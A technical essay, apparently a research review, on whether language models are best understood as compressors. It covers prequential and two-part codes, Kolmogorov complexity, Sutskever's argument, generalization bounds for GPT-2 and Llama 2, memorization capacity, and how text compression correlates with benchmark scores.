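On a graph of loss against tokens read, each model's total is the area under its curve. The slower model's 4.4 billion bits come to 550 megabytes, and a training script of 100 kilobytes adds almost nothing. Storing the tokens at 16 bits each would take 2 gigabytes. A two-part code also has to include the weights, which take up the same 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, so neither model compresses this text under that code.

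A huge model can therefore have a short description if it learns quickly. Size can still lengthen the code indirectly, since a large network trained from scratch may learn slowly and encode the early data badly. Blier and Ollivier's best network beat the plain code on new labels after about 1,000 photographs, but it needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used at the start. The code is also slow to use, because Bob has to repeat the whole training run.

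The programmer Fabrice Bellard built a text compressor on this principle, using a transformer that starts untrained and learns from the file while compressing it. In tests by Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, it reduced the Reddit posts to 20.4 per cent of their size, slightly better than the researchers' own best model. They list Bellard's network at 187 million weights, which would fill 374 megabytes at two bytes each. That is more than the entire file takes up when compressed with LZMA2. The network is therefore the best text compressor in the comparison under a prequential code, but worse than LZMA2 under a two-part code.

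Whether language models are good compressors depends on the code used. Llama 2 7B compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia well if the receiver already has the model, but not if the sender has to supply the weights. Sending a training script instead of the weights wouldn't be enough, because the receiver would also need Llama's training text. A prequential code would have to transmit all of that text as well, so its length would measure compression over Llama's entire training run rather than of one gigabyte on its own.

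### Is next-token loss already a penalty on complexity?

Some researchers argue that ordinary language-model training accounts for L(model) without anyone counting it. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) make this argument about in-context learning in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*. Suppose a prompt lists pairs of numbers, x and y, connected by an unstated rule. To predict each new y, a transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. The inferred rule exists only in the transformer's internal activity as it processes the prompt, not in its weights.

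The list is now a small dataset, and the transformer acts as the training procedure. Its loss on each y is the number of bits needed to encode that y with a rule fitted to the earlier items, so the losses along the list add up to a prequential code length. Training on many such lists makes this sum small on average. A transformer that fits an elaborate rule to three noisy points will have a higher loss on the fourth. Next-token training therefore penalizes both bad fit and needless complexity in the rule the model infers from a prompt.

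Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of transformer either to predict the next unseen item in a list, as usual, or, as a control, to predict an item that had already appeared. The tasks were fitting straight lines, fitting sums of sine waves and playing Mastermind, a game in which the player deduces a hidden code from scored guesses. When the lists were short, the next-item version predicted new items better, especially on the harder tasks. With long lists the two versions did equally well, as the theory implies, because plentiful data leave little room for overfitting. In a further test with noisy points from simple curves, the control produced wiggly, high-degree curves through 15 points, while the next-item version stayed close to the true curve.

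The loss-only account can explain most of this. The two versions have different objectives, and a model trained to predict unseen items should be better at it. The prequential reading adds an explanation of why the early positions in a sequence matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained a transformer only on the second half of each list, which removes the pressure to learn from a few examples. It generalized worse from small amounts of data.

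Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their argument. A prequential code is complete only if it includes the description of the learning procedure. That description is a short program for a standard training algorithm, but for a trained transformer it includes all the weights, which next-token loss doesn't count. They answer that training on many different tasks keeps the transformer from simply memorizing one dataset. It may still be good only at tasks like those it trained on. When they gave GPT-4o the rules of Mastermind and a growing number of scored guesses, it predicted new scores worse than a small transformer trained on the game. It also did worse than a baseline that ignored the guesses and used only how often each score had occurred so far. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the result shows that next-token training on a vast range of text does not guarantee short codes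 on an unfamiliar task.

The argument applies even less well to what a model learns in its weights. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the current batch. The prequential code length of the training text is the area under the whole loss curve, and gradient descent doesn't minimize that area. Later updates can't change the early losses, and the objective doesn't favour weights that took few examples to reach. Developers could minimize the area by comparing complete training runs, but they would then be choosing designs and settings. Elmoznino and colleagues also describe gradient training as explicitly minimizing only the training error. If it still reaches simple solutions, the cause must be a simplicity bias in the network or the procedure, and that needs separate evidence.

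Learning in context may reduce what a model stores in its weights. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) prove in *Information Abundance Paradox* that when a model can use more of the preceding text, the minimum information its weights must hold to reach a given error rate stays the same or falls. This is because the model can always ignore the extra text, so it never needs more information in its weights than a model limited to less text.

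Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of books, varying only how much text the model could process at once. Accuracy on questions that the model had to answer from memory peaked at about 2,048 tokens and declined beyond that. The proof shows only that weights can hold less, not that training makes them do so. The researchers also measured complexity by the size of the training updates, not by code length. Still, their results suggest that how well a model compresses a prompt is a poor guide to how much its weights contain.

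### Do faster learners generalize better?

When two models have equal loss on the same data, the three ways of counting lead to different predictions about which will do better on new data. If the model's bits aren't counted, the two models tie and there is no prediction. Under a two-part code, the model whose weights take fewer bits should do better. Under a prequential code, the model that needed fewer examples to learn should do better.

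The choice of code can decide whether the prediction succeeds. Blier and Ollivier also tried a *variational code*, which saves bits by specifying each weight only approximately. On CIFAR-10 the network with the shortest variational code took 89,000 bits, about twice the prequential figure, and classified either 61.6 or 66.5 per cent of new photographs correctly (the paper reports both figures). Anyone using the minimum description length rule with that code would have chosen a much worse classifier than the 93 per cent network.

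The prequential prediction rests on the idea, set out in an appendix to *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), that a simple rule takes few examples to learn. To measure this, researchers subtract the final model's code length for the data from the prequential total. Both models in the table end at 3.5 bits per token, so each would encode the full billion tokens in about 3.5 billion bits. The slower model's total exceeds this by 0.9 billion bits and the faster model's by 0.35 billion. Blier and Ollivier interpret this excess as how much information the trained weights contain about the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) use it to estimate the model's own description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a variant that subtracts the loss on separate test data, so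 that memorized details of the training data don't count.

By this estimate, the slower model holds 0.9 bits per weight, although a computer stores each weight in 16 bits. But the estimate depends as much on the training run as on the finished model. A developer could get a larger excess from an equally good final model by slowing the learning down or presenting the text in a less helpful order.

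Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the depth of the network and several training settings, and computed the excess for each one. They then compared the excess with the generalization gap, how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For an existing estimate of the information in the weights, the correlation with the gap was only 0.25. On a harder dataset, CIFAR-100, the correlation between the excess and the gap across 99 networks was again above 0.9. They also prove that the average excess is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights, under a condition they can't verify directly. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks, which had barely learned their training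 data, clearly violate that condition.

Part of this correlation is built into the measure. Yang and colleagues divided the data into 40 blocks of increasing size, so the last blocks contain a large share of the images. When a network encodes one of those blocks, it has trained on most of the data but not on that block, so its loss is close to an ordinary test loss. It is therefore unsurprising that the sum of these losses tracks performance on another set of unseen images. Blier and Ollivier had already observed that a prequential code is efficient because the model generalizes at each stage. The excess is a convenient way to estimate generalization without setting data aside, but the correlation doesn't show that a short description causes a network to generalize.

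Yang and colleagues leave transformers and language to future work, and the prediction needs restating for language models. Image classifiers train on the same pictures many times, so two can both reach a training loss near zero and still perform differently on new pictures. When a language model trains on each text only once, its final training loss is in effect its loss on new text of the same kind. Two such models with equal final loss generalize equally well to that kind of text by definition, however fast they learned, so the prediction can only concern other material. A fair test would train pairs of language models to the same final loss along different curves, like the two in the table, and compare them on kinds of text or tasks that were not in their training data.

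## Whether short descriptions explain generalization

A two-part or prequential code gives an upper limit on a model's description length, but a shorter description may always exist. The strongest version of the compression account is that large networks generalize because training leads them towards the shortest program that accounts for their data.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The first million digits of pi also have low complexity, although they look random. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because a program can do little better than contain the whole list. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a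 fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two languages.

Hardly any strings have a program much shorter than themselves. At most one in 524,288 strings of a given length has a program that is shorter by 20 bits or more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this fact to reinterpret the "no free lunch" theorems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. According to one of these theorems, all learning methods do equally badly when their accuracy is averaged over every possible dataset. But nearly all possible datasets have no pattern to learn. Real datasets compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that this shared property lets one kind of network learn from very different data.

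Solomonoff's ideal predictor applies the same idea to prediction. It considers only programs that reproduce the observations so far, and a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose the observations are 010101. One program repeats "01" forever, and another prints it three times and then prints only zeros. If the second program is 10 bits longer, its weight is 1/1,024 of the first's. Nobody can carry out this rule exactly, because no procedure can find all the programs that fit.

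### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever's 2023 talk addressed a puzzle about training on unlabelled data. With labelled examples, he said, a theorem guarantees success. If a network has a low training error and there are many more examples than adjustable degrees of freedom, it will also do well on new examples from the same source. No such theorem covers a network that trains on raw text and then has to do something else, such as classify film reviews. The training optimizes one objective and the developer cares about another. His explanation of why it works anyway has four steps:

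1. A good compressor that receives two datasets together, X and Y, uses the patterns in X to shorten Y. For the ideal compressor, which replaces data with the shortest program, this is a theorem: K(X, Y) equals K(X) + K(Y|X), apart from a small logarithmic term. Here K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that prints Y when it can consult X.
2. The ideal compressor leaves almost no benefit unclaimed. This is also a theorem. Any rival compressor is itself a program, so the shortest program for Y can exceed the rival's code by no more than the length of the rival's software, plus a constant.
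3. A large network trained by gradient descent approximates the ideal compressor, and larger networks approximate it better. This is a conjecture. Sutskever's grounds for it are that a neural network is a circuit that can run small programs, and that gradient descent searches through the possible settings of that circuit.
4. Training a network to predict unlabelled text therefore helps on later tasks, as far as the text contains anything useful for them. This conclusion depends on the conjecture in step 3.

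Suppose X alone takes 10,000 bits, Y alone takes 1,000, and the two together take 10,400. Once the compressor has X, Y takes only 400 more bits. The 600 bits saved are structure the two datasets share. If X is a body of English text and Y a set of labelled reviews, the shared structure might include grammar and the meanings of words such as "dreadful".

The two theorems guarantee less than they appear to. If the rival compressor's software takes up 100 kilobytes, the allowance in step 2 is 800,000 bits, which is negligible for a terabyte of text. But the plain list of CIFAR-10 labels takes only 166,000 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing on a task of that size. Sutskever also noted that unlabelled data may be useless, as random noise would be. A user of the ideal compressor could be confident only that nobody else had extracted much more from the same data.

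He cited as evidence a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a transformer learned to predict the next pixel of unlabelled images. After further training on labelled images, the network reached about 99 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Simple classifiers that used the network's internal representations also became more accurate as its pixel predictions improved. The experiment confirms that unlabelled data can help with a later task, but it doesn't test whether the network found anything like the shortest program. Another theory of why pixel prediction is useful would fit the results equally well.

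A blog post that reconstructs the talk, *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, calls the conjecture "a complicated matter". Its author takes the success of neural networks as a hint that gradient descent is good at finding short programs, and denies that this is circular for anyone who already accepts that short programs generalize better. That is a fair defence of the inference, but if the only evidence that a network contains a short program is that it generalizes, we can't cite the short program to explain the generalization. Someone has to measure the program's length, or at least the bias towards short programs, independently of how well the network generalizes.

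### Networks that fit anything

Sutskever acknowledged that a full measure of compression includes the length of the parameters' description, which log loss leaves out. The blog post gives the extreme example of a hundred-layer transformer whose weights are all zero. It takes up as much storage as any other network of that design, but a few bits of code could replace it because it gives the same output for every input. Networks of the same size can therefore have very different description lengths, and the objective doesn't favor the shorter ones.

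*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives the best-known demonstration of this freedom. The researchers replaced the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained a network with the same settings as before. The network fitted the random labels perfectly. On new images its error rate was 90 per cent, which is chance level with ten classes.

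So two networks of the same design can both fit their training labels even though one of them is useless on new images. Their description lengths differ, however. Goldblum and colleagues prove that a classifier that fits random labels perfectly almost certainly has a description about as long as the list of labels, which is 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10. For the true labels, Blier and Ollivier's prequential code, which also gives the receiver the trained network, took only 45,300 bits. Given the same photographs and training program, the network that generalizes therefore has a description less than a third as long as the one that doesn't.

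This fits the compression account, but it doesn't establish that training favors short descriptions, because random labels have none. With the true labels, many settings of the weights fit perfectly and still give wrong answers on new images, yet training almost never ends up at one of these. The loss is the same for every setting that fits, so the bias toward those that generalize must come from the design of the network or the training procedure. If the bias is toward short descriptions, it is a simplicity bias.

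A language model that reads each text once can't lower its loss by memorizing passages that never recur. The problem is instead whether the rules it learns also work on later tasks, which Sutskever's conclusion is about. Two models with equal loss may use different rules that give different results on another task, so his argument holds only if a simplicity bias favours the rule that works there too.

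### The evidence for a simplicity bias

Goldblum and colleagues looked for such a bias in three ways. First, they took tables of data on subjects such as link clicks and flight delays, arranged the columns like the pixels of an image, and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the tables had no such structure. The networks still fitted the correct labels with descriptions short enough to guarantee some accuracy on new rows.

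They also defined a small language of formulas for generating number sequences and measured a sequence's complexity by the size of its shortest formula. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with short formulas, and the effect was stronger in the larger and better versions of GPT-3. By itself, this result has a simple loss-only explanation, because people write "2, 4, 6, 8" far more often than arbitrary numbers.

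The third test rules out that explanation. GPT models with random weights, which had read no text, also favoured simple continuations of number sequences. Training on log loss can't have produced this preference, so it adds something to the loss-only account. But a preference for simple output may not be the same as a preference for rules that are useful in language. For example, Reizinger and colleagues' untrained network never balanced its a's and b's after an impossible beginning, so whatever bias led their trained networks to do so had an effect only in combination with training.

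The clearest evidence that simplicity and generalization go together comes from *grokking*. A network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until, after much further training, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracked the complexity of networks as they learned modular multiplication, in which the product wraps around at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. It measured complexity using lossy compression that discards the fine detail of the weights. Each network's complexity rose while it memorized the training examples, then fell sharply as it began to answer new ones correctly.

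Only networks trained with *regularization*, an added pressure against complicated solutions, became simpler and generalized after memorizing the examples. A network trained without it also memorized them, but it stayed complex and never generalized. This supports the compression account, because the simpler of two networks that both fit the training data was the one that generalized. But minimizing the loss alone did not produce the simpler network in this experiment, and the researchers had to add the pressure towards simplicity. That counts against the view that gradient descent will find the short program if it runs for long enough.

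Some evidence on large models counts against a strong simplicity bias. A program that decodes a shift cipher for any shift is hardly longer than one that decodes only rot-13, and shorter than a table of separate solutions. A learner that favoured short programs strongly enough should therefore have found the general rule. But in McCoy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 failed almost completely on all but the three shifts common on the Web. Simple baselines also beat popular language models on randomly generated formal languages. Large models may well have some bias towards simplicity, but in these cases it was too weak to overcome the lack of examples.

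### Deriving a guarantee from a short code

A theorem with a short proof connects a model's description length to its performance on new data. The proof starts with a model chosen before seeing any data. We measure its loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, on n examples drawn independently from the same source. The probability that the measured loss is, by luck, more than ε below the true average is at most e^(−2nε²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

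Training complicates this, because it selects a model after seeing the data, and among enough models some will look good by luck. The proof deals with this by giving each model its own allowance for error. If a model's code is K bits long, its allowance is δ × 2^(−K), where δ is a small number such as 0.05. As long as no code is the beginning of another, all the allowances together add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for ε gives a guarantee that holds for every model at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

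test loss ≤ training loss + range × √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The range is the difference between the largest and smallest possible losses on one example. K is the model's compressed size in bits, which is at least its Kolmogorov complexity, up to an additive constant.

For a model that compresses to one million bits, with a loss range of 1 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.06 if there are 100 million training examples. If the model's training loss is 0.10, its test loss will be at most 0.16. With 100,000 examples, the added term is about 1.9. Since no loss on this scale can exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing, and researchers call it *vacuous*. The bound is useful only if the model compresses to far fewer bits than there are examples.

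### Bounds for language models

Log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. Spreading 1 per cent of the probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens limits the loss on any token to about 22 bits. The researchers counted whole documents as examples, because the tokens within a document depend on one another.

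GPT-2's smallest version, with 124 million weights, has far too many bits for the number of documents in its training set. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token, much worse than the 15.62 from random guessing. To get a useful bound, Lotfi and colleagues had to train a different kind of network. They started from random weights that a short program can regenerate, and let training adjust only a short list of numbers, which a fixed procedure expands into changes to the full network. Only the list counts towards K. The bound for this network was 12.12 bits per token, the first bound for a language model to beat random guessing.

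However, the network with the better guarantee was a much worse language model than the ordinary GPT-2. Its loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for GPT-2, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents. This makes n much larger, so the models no longer need such severe compression. The paper can therefore use ordinary pretrained models with each weight rounded to a few bits, which still write good text. For the Llama 2 models, it uses 2 bits per weight and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The table gives the bounds in bits per token.

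| Model | Examples counted | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, ordinary | documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, trained to be compressible | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights, rounded | tokens | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights, rounded | tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
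| Llama 2 7B, rounded | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2 13B, rounded | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, rounded | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

These bounds are impressive for models of this size, and they reflect more than simple word statistics. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. Even the best of these bounds was weaker, at 10.5 bits, and the bounds got rapidly worse with longer contexts because the tables of counts grew so large.

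Within each family, though, the bound gets worse as the model grows, while the actual predictions get better. With a fixed number of bits per weight, Llama 2 70B has ten times as many bits as Llama 2 7B, so the formula's added term is about √10, or 3.2, times as large. The improvement in training loss is too small to compensate.

Counting tokens also weakens what the bound guarantees. The bound covers new draws of the next token, from the same source, after passages that already occur in the data, but it doesn't cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often uncertain even after a familiar passage, so a model can't do well by repeating what it saw. They also estimated the quantity that the bound limits for GPT-2 models of several sizes, and found that it had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with accuracy on other tasks. The bounds themselves, however, are looser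 for the larger and more accurate GPT-2 models.

### Why larger models might have relatively shorter descriptions

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that the guarantee should improve with model size. They assumed that developers train models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also derived a tighter bound, whose leading term grows with K/n rather than its square root. When K/n is 0.01, for example, its square root is 0.1, ten times as large.

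The worked example has 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and the test loss can exceed it by at most about 2.6 bits. The guarantee is informative, because it limits the test loss to about 5.5 bits, while random guessing would give about 15.6. But the permitted gap is almost as large as the training loss, and the gap researchers observe in practice is tiny.

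Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and have public training data and intermediate versions. They left out the largest model because rounding its weights damaged it too much. Among the others, larger models had better bounds, mostly because they had lower training loss, less variation in their losses and less damage from rounding. The term for the number of bits per token, which contributes most to the bound, stayed the same because the researchers used 4 bits per weight for every model.

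Finzi and colleagues used the prequential estimate, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, to test whether larger models need as many bits per weight as small ones. By this estimate, the information in a model grows roughly with the square root of its size. A model with four times as many weights, trained on four times as much text, would then contain only about twice as much information, or half as much per token of text. But for all the Pythia models, the estimate is higher than the total from counting 4 bits per weight, and it would become the lower of the two only at 20 to 30 billion weights. The claim that large models have relatively short descriptions therefore relies on extending a trend beyond the measured models.

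### A certificate or an explanation?

A non-vacuous bound of this kind rules out the possibility that a model with billions of weights fits its training text merely by luck or memorization. The bound applies only to text from the same source, and it depends on the finished model's training loss and compressed size. Explaining generalization would also require showing why training produced a model that is both accurate and compressible. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". They estimate the complexity from the shape of the loss curve but don't explain why the curve has that shape.

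Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, see a deeper problem in explanations of this kind. In the classical theory of learning, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models. In one of their examples, a buyer predicts whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. If the buyer considers only rules that draw a straight line across a chart of colour against softness, a rule that fits many past mangoes will probably work on the next one, because straight lines are too inflexible to fit a large sample by luck. This is a theorem, and it holds whether or not the true boundary between good and bad mangoes is straight.

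Neural networks that fit their training data perfectly belong to classes so flexible that this theorem gives no useful guarantee. Researchers have responded that training picks out simple models from the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with generalization. They think calling these models "simple" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

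The compression bound doesn't supply the theorem they say is missing, even though K is a property of one model, because the proof works with any code that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. A researcher could give a very complicated network the one-bit code "0", and if that network fit the data, the bound would apply to it with K = 1. The guarantee depends on only a few models having short codes, and those models need not be simple to a person or short to write in a programming language.

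If the regularities in real data have short descriptions in ordinary programming languages, a learner biased towards such descriptions will find models that fit the data and have a small K. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that real data is compressible in this way and that training favours short descriptions, though the evidence about training is weaker. On this reading, short descriptions can be part of an empirical explanation of generalization. The bound doesn't establish Sutskever's conclusion, however, because it covers only new data from the same source, and he wanted to explain why predicting text helps with tasks from other sources.

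An experiment in Lotfi and colleagues' 2024 paper comes closer to explaining generalization than the paper's bounds do. The researchers trained some GPT-2 models on number sequences that followed short formulas, and others on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, recall of the random sequences fell much faster than recall of the structured ones. The training objective alone gives no reason to expect this difference, but we would expect it if a rule takes fewer bits to store than a list.

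### When a model runs out of room

A model may also learn general patterns because it has no room left to memorize, which doesn't require any preference for short programs. Testing this requires measuring how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did so with random strings in *How much do language models memorize?* Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a list of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can lower its loss on them only by storing them.

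Morris and colleagues measured memorization by code length. If a trained model can encode one of these 704-bit strings in 200 bits, it has memorized the other 504. They added up the memorized bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total stopped rising. This plateau is the model's capacity. For transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, it was about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equal to the content of 35,700 of the random strings.

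Increasing the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added bits were not used to store data. All these figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on passages of real text, with duplicates removed. A model's capacity in bits can be used to predict how many passages it can store. If a much better model needs 250 bits to encode a typical passage, the model with 6.86 million weights would run out of room at about 100,000 passages, and a model with twice the capacity at about 200,000. In the experiments, the loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The change came at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the model. One theory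 Morris and colleagues mention is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

This result is the kind of evidence needed to support the compression account. The loss-only account predicts that a model with too little data will overfit, but not how much data is enough. A model's capacity, measured in a separate experiment on random strings, predicts how much ordinary text the model needs before it starts to generalize. Even if two models both had a loss near zero on the same small dataset, their capacities would indicate which one needs more data to reach that point.

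The models kept memorizing while they had spare capacity, and their predictions on new text got worse. A strong simplicity bias, or preference for short descriptions, should have limited this memorization. In the grokking experiment, the regularized network went from memorizing to generalizing even though it had enough capacity to memorize all its examples. Limited capacity and pressure towards simplicity therefore seem to be separate causes of generalization, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

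The figure of 3.6 bits per weight does not hold for every network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to small transformers that had to memorize random labels, and measured only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from a different method. To predict where a model will begin to generalize, we have to measure the capacity of that type of network under that type of training.

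Morris and colleagues also tested a prediction on larger models. A *membership inference* attack uses a model's loss on a passage to judge whether the passage was in its training data. They fitted a curve to results from their smaller models, relating the attack's success to the ratio of capacity to dataset size. They then trained two larger models on dataset sizes for which the curve predicted particular scores, on a scale where 50 means random guessing and 100 means perfect detection.

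| Predicted score | Observed, 124 million weights | Observed, 1.56 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| 75 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| 95 | 98.0 | 95.9 |

Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points. Three of the six are within about that margin, and the worst is off by more than 9 points. The curve still extends well to a model far larger than most of those it was fitted to. But the curve's accuracy doesn't test the capacity figure, because capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and a curve fitted to the ratio of weights to data would have made nearly the same predictions. The turning point is a better test because the capacity and the dataset size, both measured in bits, have to match there.

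Current language models are far past that turning point. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at one bit per token, that text would contain more than 500 times as much information as the model can hold. Lack of room can explain why such a model doesn't store most of its training text word for word, but not why one model learns better general patterns than another when both ran out of room early in training.

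## Whether better text compression goes with higher ability

We can't judge which of today's models is the most able from capacity, but we might be able to from the number of bits each one needs to encode text that none of them has seen. To test this, we could compare several models and check whether those that need fewer bits also score higher on tests.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

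Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared text compression with ability in 31 public models. Nineteen were general models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen; nine were built for code and three for mathematics. They used average scores on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as a practical stand-in for intelligence.

The text used to test compression has to be new, because a model may have memorized older text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on text from each month between 2017 and 2023. Meta's LLaMA and its successor Llama 2 compressed BBC news articles about equally well until early 2020, roughly where LLaMA's training text ends. LLaMA then got rapidly worse, while Llama 2 held steady until its training text ended in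 September 2022. Huang and colleagues used web pages and mathematics papers from September and October 2023 and Python code from June to September 2023, with roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each.

They measured compression in bits per character:

bits per character = (sum of −log₂ of the probability given to each token) / (number of characters)

Dividing by characters makes models with different token lists comparable. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 bits per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.8 bits. The first model needs 600 bits for the passage, or 0.60 bits per character, while the second needs 560, or 0.56 per character, despite its higher loss per token. Huang and colleagues also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of preceding text, since more text would shorten the code without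 helping on the short benchmark questions.

| Ability | Text compressed | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | 19 | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code | 3 | 28 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | 19 | −0.953 |

A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a descending straight line, and the Llama 2 family comes close to that. From the 7B to the 13B model, the compressed size of web pages fell from 0.612 to 0.581 bits per character, and the average knowledge score rose from 51.1 to 55.7. The 70B model compressed the pages to 0.527 bits per character and scored 63.1. For each hundredth of a bit saved per character, the score rose by about 1.5 points in the first step and 1.4 in the second.

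Some of the researchers' choices strengthened the correlation. They left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models gave suspiciously high probability to even the least predictable tokens of two benchmarks, a sign that the questions were in their training data. All three scored above the fitted line. With them included, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.89 instead of −0.953. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the researchers hid the answer options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. With the options shown, as is usual, the relation was markedly weaker, and the Yi and Qwen models gained nearly 20 points on average. The text also had to match the ability being tested, since compression of web pages was a much poorer guide to mathematics scores than compression of mathematics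 papers.

There are good reasons for each of these choices, and the correlation remains high without the first. But the choices limit the claim that "compression represents intelligence" to base models that weren't trained for the test, and to how well they compress text on the test's subject.

### A log loss in other units

Huang and colleagues point out that bits per character is the model's loss per character, so their result means that models with a lower log loss on new text about a subject do better on tests of that subject. We would expect this on the loss-only account as much as on the compression account. A model that assigns high probability to the next line of a new mathematics paper has learned something about mathematics, whether or not we call its training compression.

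The result would have supported the compression account if the researchers had counted the models' own bits and still found the correlation. They left those bits out, reasoning that they become negligible when a model compresses enough text, but their own text was far too short for that. As with Delétang and colleagues' gigabyte of Wikipedia, counting the weights would make the larger models the worst compressors, although they mostly have the highest scores. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 70B would have to compress about 12 trillion characters before its weights and compressed text together took up less space than the 7B model's.

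### Newer models and a curve

The models in the 2024 comparison are now old, but the relation has held up in newer ones. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code collected in July 2026. The models that compressed the scientific papers and code best also tended to score highest on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.884 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783). This figure compares only the order of the models on the two measures, so it can't show whether the relation is linear, and it doesn't account for model size.

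Model size may explain much of the correlation between compression and ability. Tan and colleagues found that a formula containing only a model's number of weights accounts for 91.5 per cent of the variation in compression. Larger models also usually train on more text with more computing power, and they tend to do better on exams. The correlation with MMLU scores doesn't control for size, so we can't tell from it whether better compressors are also more able among models of the same size.

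Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, disputed the straight line itself. When they applied the earlier method to newer models built for code, they found no clear correlation. They then changed three things:

- **The tests.** The earlier study used three benchmarks of Python programming. Theirs covered several languages and four kinds of task: writing code, repairing it, explaining it and predicting what it does.
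- **The text.** They compressed 17 million characters in nine languages, from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.
- **The form of the answers.** Base models often answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. The researchers gave each model a short course of extra training on at most 4,995 examples, and stopped once nearly all its answers were readable. On one benchmark, the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B fell from 136 to 1.

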